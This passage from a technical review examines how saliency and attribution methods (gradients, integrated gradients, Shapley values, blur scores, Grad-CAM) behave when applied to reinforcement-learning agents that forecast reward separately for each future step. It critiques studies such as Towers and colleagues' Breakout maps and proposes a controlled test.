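A gradient map of the difference would therefore mostly reflect rewards from several steps to well over 100 steps away. This may be enough to compare the near and more distant future, and it needs only two outputs.

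The value is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards, so exact values at enough discount factors would determine every reward separately. In practice, small errors in the values make the reward estimates too inaccurate to use. For example, if there are only two rewards, then V = r₀ + γr₁, and the values at γ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99 give r₁ = (V₀.₉₉ − V₀.₉₈)/0.01. An error of 0.01 in either value changes the estimate of r₁ by 1.

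#### Simulated rollouts

If a simulator is available, researchers can run the agent forward from the current state and record when rewards arrive. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this approach in a system that answers questions about an agent in ordinary language. Their agent controlled two pumps to keep the water in four connected tanks at the right levels. They chose simulation because it works with an existing agent without retraining.

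A rollout gives the rewards that follow from the agent's behavior, which differ from the rewards TRD predicts whenever its network is wrong. Rollout rewards also come from the simulator rather than from a network, so there is usually no gradient from them back to the observation. Kim and colleagues calculated feature importance separately, with a method based on Shapley values, and explained the agent's chosen pump voltages instead of its future rewards.

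Hiding a feature from the agent and repeating the simulation would show whether the agent needs that feature to play well, much like the credit that Beechey and colleagues calculated for the return obtained. Neither method shows what the network's forecast depends on.

Rollouts are better suited to checking the forecasts. Averaging many replays from one frame can test the predicted reward at each distance as well as the total value. If the true probability of a reward at some step were 0.3, the fraction of 100 replays with a reward at that step would typically be within about 0.05 of it. Towers and colleagues compared their agents' scores and total values with those of the originals, but they did not report checking the separate outputs against rollouts, so the accuracy of their forecasts at t+40 is unknown.

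## How importance at each reward distance adds up to importance for the whole value

A network with TRD outputs predicts reward separately for each reward distance, and one can draw a saliency map for any of these predictions. The predictions add up to the ordinary value, but their maps add up to the value's map only under some saliency methods.

### Methods whose maps add up

Write v₀(x), v₁(x) and so on for the discounted rewards that the network predicts at each distance from observation x, and L(x) for its prediction of everything later. With N separate forecasts,

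V(x) = v₀(x) + v₁(x) + … + vₖ(x) + L(x), where k = N − 1

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so for every pixel i

∂V/∂xᵢ = ∂v₀/∂xᵢ + ∂v₁/∂xᵢ + … + ∂vₖ/∂xᵢ + ∂L/∂xᵢ

Adding the gradient maps pixel by pixel, with their signs kept, therefore gives exactly the gradient map of V. This holds even when the forecasts are wrong, because it depends only on the network's outputs, not on the real rewards. But the sum has to include the map of L, because L can contain most of the value, and without it the other maps may add up to something quite unlike the map of V.

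Integrated gradients average each derivative along a path and multiply it by the feature's difference from the baseline. The attributions for separate outputs still add up to the attributions for their sum, provided every output has the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues list this property, linearity, among their requirements for an attribution method. If a network computes a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions should be a times those of f₁ plus b times those of f₂.

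The simplified Breakout value function from earlier, V = 2x₁ + 4 · min(x₂, 1), can serve as a check. Suppose the network predicts a near reward of 1.5x₁ and a distant reward of 0.5x₁ + 4 · min(x₂, 1), which add up to V. With the ball at x₁ = 0.5 and a tunnel of width x₂ = 1.5, the attributions are:

| Method and feature | Near reward | Distant reward | Whole value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ball | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
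| Gradient, tunnel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), ball | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), tunnel | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients from (0.8, 1), ball | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients from (0.8, 1), tunnel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up. But if someone used the baseline (0, 0) for the near reward and (0.8, 1) for the distant one, the ball would get 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6 and the tunnel 0. The total of +0.6 would match neither difference in value, because the value is 5 higher than at the first baseline and 0.6 lower than at the second.

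A shared baseline can be neutral for the whole value without being neutral at each distance. Suppose the network predicts a near reward of 3 and a distant reward of 2 for the current frame, but a near reward of 2 and a distant reward of 3 for the baseline frame. The attributions then add up to 0 for V, +1 for the near reward and −1 for the distant reward.

Shapley values also add up across distances, because each is a weighted average of the changes in an output as a feature becomes known, and the weights don't depend on the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list additivity among the four properties that together determine Shapley values uniquely. For the values to add up, the rule for filling in unknown features must be the same at every distance. Signed occlusion scores also add up if every output is tested on the same altered frames.

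For action values, the separate forecasts and the whole value must also be for the same action. In the driving example, hiding the car didn't affect the value of steering left but raised the value of the best action by 0.5. The changes in the separate forecasts for steering left would therefore add up to zero and wouldn't match a map of the best action's value.

The derivation works for any way of writing the value as a sum. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) divides the value by type of reward and draws a map for each type. *Separating value functions across time-scales* starts with the value for a low discount factor, then adds the change in value at each step to a higher one. Each step doubles the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), as in 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975. The signed gradient maps of the starting value and these changes add up to the map of the value for the highest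 discount factor.

Adding up correctly is no evidence that a map is faithful. If a program scrambled the pixels of every gradient map in the same way, the scrambled maps would still add up perfectly. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to integrated gradients and Shapley values for a single future reward, just as it does for V.

### Squared scores can reverse a ranking

The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues scores a region by half the squared change in the value. If blurring the region changes the near reward by a and the distant reward by b, the score for their sum is

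½(a + b)² = ½a² + ½b² + ab

The last part, the cross term ab, appears in neither of the separate scores. It is positive if the two changes have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs.

In an invented example, blurring the ball changes the predicted near reward by −0.5 and the predicted distant reward by +0.4, perhaps because the network becomes less sure that the ball is about to hit a brick and expects the reward later instead. Blurring the bricks changes only the predicted distant reward, by −0.2.

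| | Near reward | Distant reward | Whole value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from blurring the ball | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Change from blurring the bricks | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Score for the ball | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Score for the bricks | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The ball scores higher than the bricks at both distances, but on the map of the whole value the bricks score four times as high as the ball. The ball's separate scores add up to 0.205, and its cross term of −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2 cancels nearly all of that.

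All the scores are correct. Blurring the ball changes the total less than blurring the bricks does, because it mostly changes the predicted timing of the reward. Someone who saw only the map of V might conclude that the network hardly uses the ball, although its forecasts at both distances depend more on the ball than on the bricks.

Signed maps would show the cause of the reversal, because the ball's −0.5 and +0.4 add up to −0.1. They would not prevent it, since a change of −0.1 is still smaller in magnitude than one of −0.2.

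Cross terms can also make the score for the whole value larger than the sum of the separate scores. Suppose a feature raises each of ten predicted rewards by 0.1. Its separate scores are 0.005 each, or 0.05 together, but its score for the whole value is ½ × 1² = 0.5. A feature that raises just one reward by 1 scores 0.5 either way. Adding up the squared maps makes the first feature look a tenth as important as the second, even though both change the value by the same amount. The 40 separate forecasts and L form 820 pairs of outputs, each with its own cross term.

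### Grad-CAM, absolute values and rescaled maps

Grad-CAM preserves sums until its last step. Its channel weights are averages of derivatives, so the weights for V are the sums of the weights for the separate forecasts. The last step, a ReLU, sets negative results to zero, so the separate maps may not add up to the map of V. If a position scores +0.6 for the near reward and −0.4 for the distant one, the two maps show 0.6 and 0, but the map of V shows 0.2. If the scores are +0.3 and −0.5, the near map shows 0.3 and the map of V shows 0.

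After the ReLU, the separate maps can therefore add up to more than the map of V but never to less. Sarpong and Commey mark Grad-CAM as linear in their table of methods, but it is linear only before the ReLU, so leaving out that step would make the separate maps add up to the map of V.

Taking absolute values can also hide the fact that derivatives cancel. If a pixel's derivative is +2 for the near reward and −2 for the distant one, the pixel is equally bright on both maps but dark on the map of V. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows absolute-derivative maps for an agent playing Seaquest, with the predicted return split into two channels instead of by time. One channel's map emphasized refilling oxygen, and the other's emphasized shooting sharks and the places where sharks tend to appear. These maps don't show whether a pixel that matters to both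 channels pushes them in the same direction or in opposite directions.

Rescaling each map to its own maximum makes faint maps readable but removes the information about their relative sizes. Here is another invented example:

| | Ball | Bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the near reward | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Influence on the distant reward | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Distant minus near | −0.38 | −0.06 |
| Near map, rescaled | 1 | 0.25 |
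| Distant map, rescaled | 0.5 | 1 |
| Distant minus near, rescaled maps | −0.5 | +0.75 |

The bricks influence the distant reward less than the near one, but subtracting the rescaled maps gives them a large positive score, only because they have become more important relative to the ball. Towers and colleagues normalized both their maps for single rewards and the map of the difference between two distances, so their pictures can't show whether a feature's influence rose or fell in reward units.

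### Total influence and relative importance

A feature can "matter less" for distant rewards in two ways, and either can happen without the other. Its total influence may shrink, so that changing the feature moves the forecast less, or its share may shrink, so that it accounts for less of the combined influence of all the features.

Discounting by itself reduces the total influence and leaves the shares alone. Let r̂ₖ(x) be the predicted reward at distance k before discounting. Then vₖ(x) = γᵏ · r̂ₖ(x), and

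∂vₖ/∂xᵢ = γᵏ · ∂r̂ₖ/∂xᵢ

The factor γᵏ is the same for every feature, so it cancels when one feature's score is divided by another's or by the total. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that for linear methods, doubling a model's output doubles all of its attributions. Squared scores shrink faster, by γ²ᵏ, but their shares don't change either. At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 40 steps, γᵏ is 0.67 and γ²ᵏ is 0.45.

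Suppose the ball has an influence of 0.60 on the immediate reward and the bricks have an influence of 0.20. Two of the things that could happen at a distance of 40 steps are:

| | Ball | Bricks | Bricks' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0.60 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 40 steps away, with discounting as the only change | 0.40 | 0.13 | 25% |
| 40 steps away, with undiscounted influences of 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 75% |

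In the last row, the bricks have the same total influence as they had on the immediate reward, but their share has tripled because the ball's influence has fallen sharply. Only a change in share like this one shows that the network relies on a different mix of features for distant rewards.

Total influence can fade with distance for reasons other than discounting. Because distant rewards are hard to time, a network may forecast nearly the same reward at distance 40 for every frame, so no feature would change that forecast much. Dividing the map by γᵏ corrects only for discounting. Reporting the total influence next to the shares also helps, since shares mean little when the total is close to zero. If the ball scores 0.002 and the bricks 0.001, an error of 0.001 in either score could make them equal.

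Discounting affects each feature's share of the importance on a map of the whole value, V, because it determines how much each reward distance contributes to the sum. Suppose the ball influences only the immediate reward and the bricks influence only the reward 40 steps away, by equal amounts before discounting. On the gradient map of V, the ball's share is 99% at γ = 0.9, 60% at γ = 0.99 and 51% at γ = 0.999, although the undiscounted forecasts are the same in all three cases.

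One can calculate this effect for a single trained network. Multiplying the gradient map for distance k by (γ′/γ)ᵏ gives the map under another discount factor γ′, if the policy and the undiscounted forecasts stay the same. This doesn't work for L, which mixes rewards from many distances.

### Why agents with different discount factors are hard to compare

Another approach, which may seem simpler, is to train one agent with a low discount factor and another with a high one, then compare their maps. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on six Atari games with seven discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9999, using five random seeds for each setting. They compared the agents' blur maps on the same 100 frames from each game.

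In Guo and colleagues' Breakout example, the map was brightest around the ball at γ = 0.9 and around the display of remaining lives at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.99, it highlighted both. In Seaquest, the agent with γ = 0.9 focused on an enemy approaching from the left, while agents with higher discount factors attended to the oxygen bar, which matters later. They concluded that agents with high discount factors learn to attend to objects that matter only in the long run.

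Random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain these differences, because maps from agents that differed only in their random seed had an average correlation of 0.924 at the default setting. The discount factor seems to change which features agents use, but the experiment doesn't show that reward distance is the reason.

One reason is that the agents also play differently. The Seaquest agent with γ = 0.9 scored 15% higher than the one with γ = 0.99, and in Ms. Pac-Man the difference was 18%. The agents with γ = 0.9999 had settled on inferior policies and performed poorly. In Breakout, a player who often misses the ball has more reason to depend on the number of lives left, so the lives display could stand out partly because the agent plays badly, and not only because it values distant rewards.

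The networks may also have learned different internal features, even where the agents play equally well. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared QR-DQN and PPO agents in Breakout that had identical network architectures and both scored about 400. The bricks had a much larger share of the saliency for QR-DQN than for PPO. Those agents differed in their learning algorithm rather than their discount factor, but the result shows that saliency maps can differ greatly between agents with similar scores.

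The discount factor can affect learning even when it doesn't change which policy is best. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a task in which always going left is the best policy at every discount factor. Agents with a separate table entry for each state learned well at all of them, but agents that had to generalize between states learned better at some discount factors than at others. The researchers suspected that this depended on how much the gap in value between the best and second-best actions varied from state to state. Two agents with different discount factors may therefore have different saliency maps because one learned more easily.

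The maps of Guo and colleagues also explain the policy's logits instead of a predicted reward. Because each map is divided by its own sum, the maps can show that an object's share changed, but not whether its total influence changed.

Learning several values in one network, as Fedus and colleagues did, removes part of the problem because all the outputs share the same internal features. But the outputs may still be based on different future actions, as in fixed-horizon learning. TRD avoids both problems. For the same frame and current action, any difference between the gradient maps of two TRD outputs comes from the last layer's weights, which are separate for each reward distance.

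## Evidence that feature importance changes with reward distance

The most direct evidence comes from Towers and colleagues, who retrained a Breakout agent with N = 40 and applied Grad-CAM to its separate reward forecasts. For the same observation, they drew one map for the nearest predicted reward (t+1) and another for the most distant (t+40), then subtracted the first from the second.

### Three Breakout frames

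In the main example, the t+1 map was brightest around the ball, which was near the middle of the screen. The t+40 map gave more weight to the bricks than to the ball. The difference map was therefore negative at the ball and positive at the bricks. An appendix adds two frames from later in an episode, and one of them only partly fits the pattern:

| Breakout frame | Ball matters more for | Bricks matter more for |
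|---|---|---|
| Main example | t+1 | t+40 |
| Middle of an episode | t+1 | t+40 |
| End of an episode | t+40 | t+40 |

In the last frame, the t+40 map highlighted the ball strongly, but the t+1 map did not. Towers and colleagues had not expected this and said the reason was unclear.

One possible reason is that the ball matters most for the steps on which it might hit a brick. Late in an episode, when fewer bricks are left, the ball may travel a long way between hits. Its exact position then has little effect on the reward at the next step, which will be zero anyway, but may determine whether it hits a brick on step 40. If so, the ball's importance depends on when the next hit is expected, and the pattern "ball for near rewards, bricks for distant ones" holds only in some frames.

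The researchers supported their reading of the main example by pointing out that people would expect the number and positions of the remaining bricks to matter more in the long run than the ball does. But a map can match what people expect without matching what the network uses, and the expectation itself is debatable. In one Breakout frame, the agent predicted a reward about every 15 steps, so a reward 40 steps away may be only the second or third hit from now. Predicting whether a brick will break on exactly that step requires knowing where the ball is.

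The study also does not measure how large the shift was. The researchers rescaled each map, and they did not add up the importance of each object, compare training runs, or alter the ball and bricks to see how the two forecasts responded. They published one video that shows the map for each distance in the main example, and another that compares the first and last predicted rewards throughout an episode. The videos show more cases but have the same limitations.

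### Which reward t+40 refers to

With N = 40, the label t+40 could refer to the last single reward, at distance 39, or to L, the sum of all rewards from distance 40 onwards.

The paper's numbering doesn't settle whether output 40 is a single reward or the sum. The numbering starts at 0, which would make output 40 the sum, but the paper then numbers the last single reward N and the sum N + 1. The paper describes t+40 as the most distant expected reward, which suggests a single step.

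The bar charts in the thesis also suggest a single step. They have 40 bars, labeled t+1 to t+40, and the scale of the Breakout chart ends at 0.6. If a brick broke every 15 steps for the rest of a long game, the discounted sum from distance 40 onwards would be between 4 and 5, so one of the bars would be far taller than the others. But the charts and the saliency maps may not use the same outputs. The sample code in the thesis makes the last output a sum, and a program that simply mapped the first and last outputs would have used it. The meaning of t+40 in the maps therefore remains unclear:

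| How the labels might work | t+1 map | t+40 map |
|---|---|---|
| They count the single rewards from 1, as in the bar charts | Distance 0 | Distance 39 |
| They match the time index in the definition of the outputs | Distance 1 | All rewards from distance 40 onwards |
| They stand for the first and last outputs | Distance 0 | All rewards from distance 40 onwards |

The difference affects how surprising the result is. If the reward is constant and γ = 0.99, half of the sum comes from distances of 109 steps or more. The bricks should matter for a long-run total because each remaining brick is a possible reward. It is less obvious why they would matter for whether a brick breaks on one particular step. If t+40 means the sum, the maps compare the next reward with long-run reward in general and give little information about a reward 40 steps away.

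### What first-layer Grad-CAM can show

Towers and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the network's first convolutional layer. In the standard DQN network, this layer has 32 channels on a 20 by 20 grid, and each activation depends on a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in the four frames. The near and distant maps use the same activations. Before the ReLU and the rescaling, they differ only in the weights wₖ of the channels:

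distant map − near map = Σₖ (wₖ,distant − wₖ,near) · Aᵏ

Two patches with identical pixels have identical activations, so they get the same score wherever they are on the screen. The map can show that brick-like patterns gained weight at t+40, but not that the network uses the number of bricks or the position of a particular one, although the researchers explained the result this way.

The weights can also cause the map to highlight the wrong place. Suppose a channel is active only at the bricks. The derivative of the distant forecast with respect to the channel's activation is 0.02 at each of 300 positions in the open part of the screen and −0.01 at each of 100 positions over the bricks. The channel's weight is the average derivative, (300 × 0.02 − 100 × 0.01)/400 = 0.0125. Because the weight is positive, the map highlights the bricks, even though stronger activation there would lower the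 forecast.

The choice of layer matters too. In an appendix to the thesis, Towers compared Grad-CAM maps from the three convolutional layers of ordinary agents, without separate forecasts, on Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. The patch sizes in this table are those of the standard DQN network:

| Layer | Patch behind each activation | What the maps highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 by 8 pixels | Small objects such as the ball, but often not the bricks |
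| Second | 20 by 20 pixels | Larger areas around those objects, including the bricks |
| Third | 36 by 36 pixels | Outlying areas with no clear meaning |

Towers chose the second layer for an earlier user survey, partly because first-layer maps often missed the bricks. The maps for separate rewards nevertheless come from the first layer. An ordinary agent's first-layer map for its whole value also tends to highlight the ball and leave out the bricks, so the t+1 map alone is weak evidence about near rewards. The choice of layer can't fully explain the difference between the t+1 and t+40 maps, because both use the first layer. But second-layer maps might show the bricks at both distances, and nobody has reported that comparison.

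Another saliency method might also give a different result. The same appendix shows Grad-CAM and blur maps for the same networks, and Towers describes them as significantly different.

### An agent with built-in attention

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, found a difference between policy and value maps that also looks like an effect of reward distance. They built an agent that can pass on only a small summary of each frame to the layers that choose actions and estimate value. The agent's network first turns the frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, each with a list of numbers called a key, kᵢⱼ, and another list, uᵢⱼ, that holds the content to pass on. A recurrent layer produces a query q. The attention to each position is

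Aᵢⱼ = exp(q · kᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(q · k)

where the sum runs over all positions. The summary is the weighted average Σ Aᵢⱼuᵢⱼ. The agent has four such mechanisms, called attention heads, each with its own query.

In Ms. Pac-Man, attention spread along corridors that the player might take next. Mott and colleagues drew blur maps of the policy and the value to find out which depended on these areas. The policy depended mostly on the area around Ms. Pac-Man, while the value depended on places further along several possible paths. These places matched the attention head focused furthest ahead. The researchers described this as longer-term planning or scanning.

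Some evidence suggests that the attention maps are faithful. When the researchers set all attention weights below a tenth of the maximum to zero, scores in four games did not get worse. They also pasted a fish into a Seaquest frame at a place and time where none had appeared in training, and the agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired.

However, comparing the policy with the value doesn't separate near rewards from distant ones, because the value includes the next pellet as well as pellets at the end of the corridor. The attention also can't vary with reward distance, because the policy and the value use the same four summaries. The link between the value and distant paths depends on the network's design, too. In a comparison agent without attention, the blur map of the value mostly highlighted the displayed score.

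These maps suggest a more precise experiment, using an agent that makes a separate reward forecast for each future step. In a maze, places further along the route usually correspond to later rewards, so a pellet 10 steps ahead should matter most to the forecast for about that distance.

Other findings have the same limitation. The value and advantage maps for Enduro both explain totals over the whole future. So do the critic's maps of Space Invaders targets and Breakout tunnels, although these maps changed from frame to frame. The CoinRun agent used scenery to estimate the time left, which shows that a feature can help predict when a reward will come without helping to cause it, but this evidence also concerned a single total value.

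### Maps of immediate reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict only one immediate reward, the opposite extreme from a long-run total. They trained the networks on recorded play by expert agents and drew blur maps of the outputs. In Breakout, the ball was the most consistently salient object. This agrees with the t+1 map in the main example and makes sense, because a brick can break only if the ball is close to it.

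In Seaquest, the most salient area was the score display, because the game updates the score on the same step as the reward and the network only had to detect a change in the digits. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to help. Removing the score from the screen made the Seaquest network's output much noisier but hardly changed the Breakout network's.

These networks receive the observation that follows the action, so they recognize a reward that has just arrived. The first output of a TRD network has to predict the reward before the action takes effect, when the changed digits in Seaquest would not yet be visible. The reward networks were also separate from any agent's value network, and there was no distant forecast to compare them with. The Breakout result is therefore consistent with a special role for the ball in near rewards, but it doesn't show that this role shrinks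 as the distance grows.

The same study gives a good example of testing what a saliency map suggests. In a small grid world, an agent earned a reward for covering a goal block. The gradient map led Michaud and colleagues to suspect that the network's prediction depended only on whether a goal was still visible. When they gave the network an image with no goal, it predicted a reward of nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. They also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and a version of Grad-CAM, and reported that these worked poorly in their setting. This is another reason to check the TRD maps with more than one method.

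### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored input features separately for each reward distance. Several report closely related analyses, including some on tasks with named inputs, where researchers don't have to decide which pixels belong to which object.

Kim and colleagues' system has most of the parts needed to measure how feature importance changes with reward distance. It scores state variables, forecasts when rewards will arrive and can divide the expected reward by type, but it does not score the variables for each future reward.

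The water-tank task would be a good test of whether saliency maps show how feature importance changes with reward distance. In the usual four-tank setup, the upper tanks drain into the lower ones, and the aim is to control the lower levels. The level in an upper tank should matter little for the immediate reward and more for later ones, after the water has had time to flow down. We would know the correct pattern from the physics, which is rarely possible in an Atari game.

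Beechey and colleagues give exact Shapley values for named features. In one of their examples, an agent rolls several dice and may re-roll some of them. A die's Shapley value is negative if and only if the best policy is to re-roll it. However, these values are for the whole expected return and do not separate rewards by when they arrive.

Another reason for caution in comparing agents with different discount factors, as Guo and colleagues did, is that raising the discount factor can change the policy and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which going left earns 10 immediately and going right earns 0, then 50, then −50. The return for going right is 50γ − 50γ², which is greater than 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. At γ = 0.5 the agent goes right, for a return of 12.5. At γ = 0.9 it goes left, because the later loss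 reduces the return for going right to 4.5. It also goes left at γ = 0.1. Saliency maps from agents with increasing discount factors therefore don't form a simple scale from short-sighted to far-sighted.

*Short-to-Long* (2026) studies what happens to a network's hidden features when it learns values for several horizons at once. If the outputs share those features, the error for the longest horizon dominates the updates unless one stops its gradient from reaching the shared layers. The paper does not examine the importance of parts of the input, but the problem could affect TRD, which also trains all its outputs through shared layers. The output L is often much larger than any single forecast, so it may influence training disproportionately. Even the map for the next reward could then reflect features that the network learned mainly for distant rewards.

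### A test that could decide the question

A better experiment would measure how each forecast responds when an object changes. Researchers could start by retraining ten Breakout agents with TRD, preferably from different teachers, because agents that share a teacher are not fully independent. A training run took Towers and colleagues about seven hours on one graphics card, so ten would take about three days. They would need to record each output's distance and keep L separate.

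The next step is to choose a few hundred frames. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* used only frames in which every object was present and none overlapped, which makes object-level scores easier to compare. The frames here should also cover early and late play and vary in how soon the ball will next hit a brick. Otherwise, an effect of the ball's timing could be mistaken for an effect of reward distance.

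For each frame, the researchers would move the ball, move the paddle or remove some bricks in the game's internal state and let the game redraw the screen. A DQN observation contains four frames, so they would have to make the change at least three steps earlier and play forward. Otherwise the ball would appear to jump. If s is the original state, s′ is the edited one and r̂ₖ is the undiscounted forecast for distance k, the influence of object o is

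Iₖ(o) = average of |r̂ₖ(s) − r̂ₖ(s′)| over all frames and edits

Moving the ball by five pixels and removing three bricks are changes of different sizes, so comparing their effects at one distance is weak evidence of which object matters more. How the ratio of their effects changes with distance is more informative. Suppose moving the ball changes the forecast by 0.30 at distance 0 and by 0.04 at distance 39, while removing the bricks changes it by 0.05 and 0.08. The ratio of bricks to ball rises from 0.17 to 2, a factor of 12. Both ratios come from the same edits, so a difference in edit size can't explain the increase. Plotting the effects at all 40 distances would show whether the shift is gradual and whether the ball becomes important again around the expected time of each hit.

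The researchers should also continue the game from both states many times, because the network's forecasts may be wrong. If the chance of a reward at some step is about 0.3, comparing 1,000 replays from each state gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the change in that chance. With 100 replays it is about 0.065, which could hide a real effect. If removing bricks changes the actual reward at distance 39 but not the forecast, the bricks affect that reward and the network has failed to learn this.

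It would make sense to test the saliency maps only after that. One could sum each object's signed scores on the same frames, using plain gradients, blurring, and Grad-CAM from each layer. A useful method should predict which edits change which forecasts. If the brick scores rise with reward distance only in first-layer Grad-CAM, the rise probably comes from the method.

An untrained network with the same structure is a necessary control. Each of its outputs has its own random weights, so its maps for distances 0 and 39 will also differ. Across many untrained networks, however, the shift should not consistently favor the bricks. If the direction of the shift were random, all ten trained agents would shift the same way in only about one in 500 experiments.

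A test case with a known answer, such as the pellets in Ms. Pac-Man, would also help. Removing a pellet that the agent would reach in 10 steps should lower the reward predicted at about 10 steps and leave the predictions for earlier steps nearly unchanged, as long as the agent still takes the same route until then. A saliency method that misses this effect could not be trusted to find a subtler change in Breakout.

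If the bricks' relative influence grows with reward distance across agents and frames, this would confirm the main pattern Towers and colleagues saw. If it grows only when a hit is due soon, the result from their end-of-episode frame was probably not due to chance, and the ball's importance depends on when it will next reach the wall.
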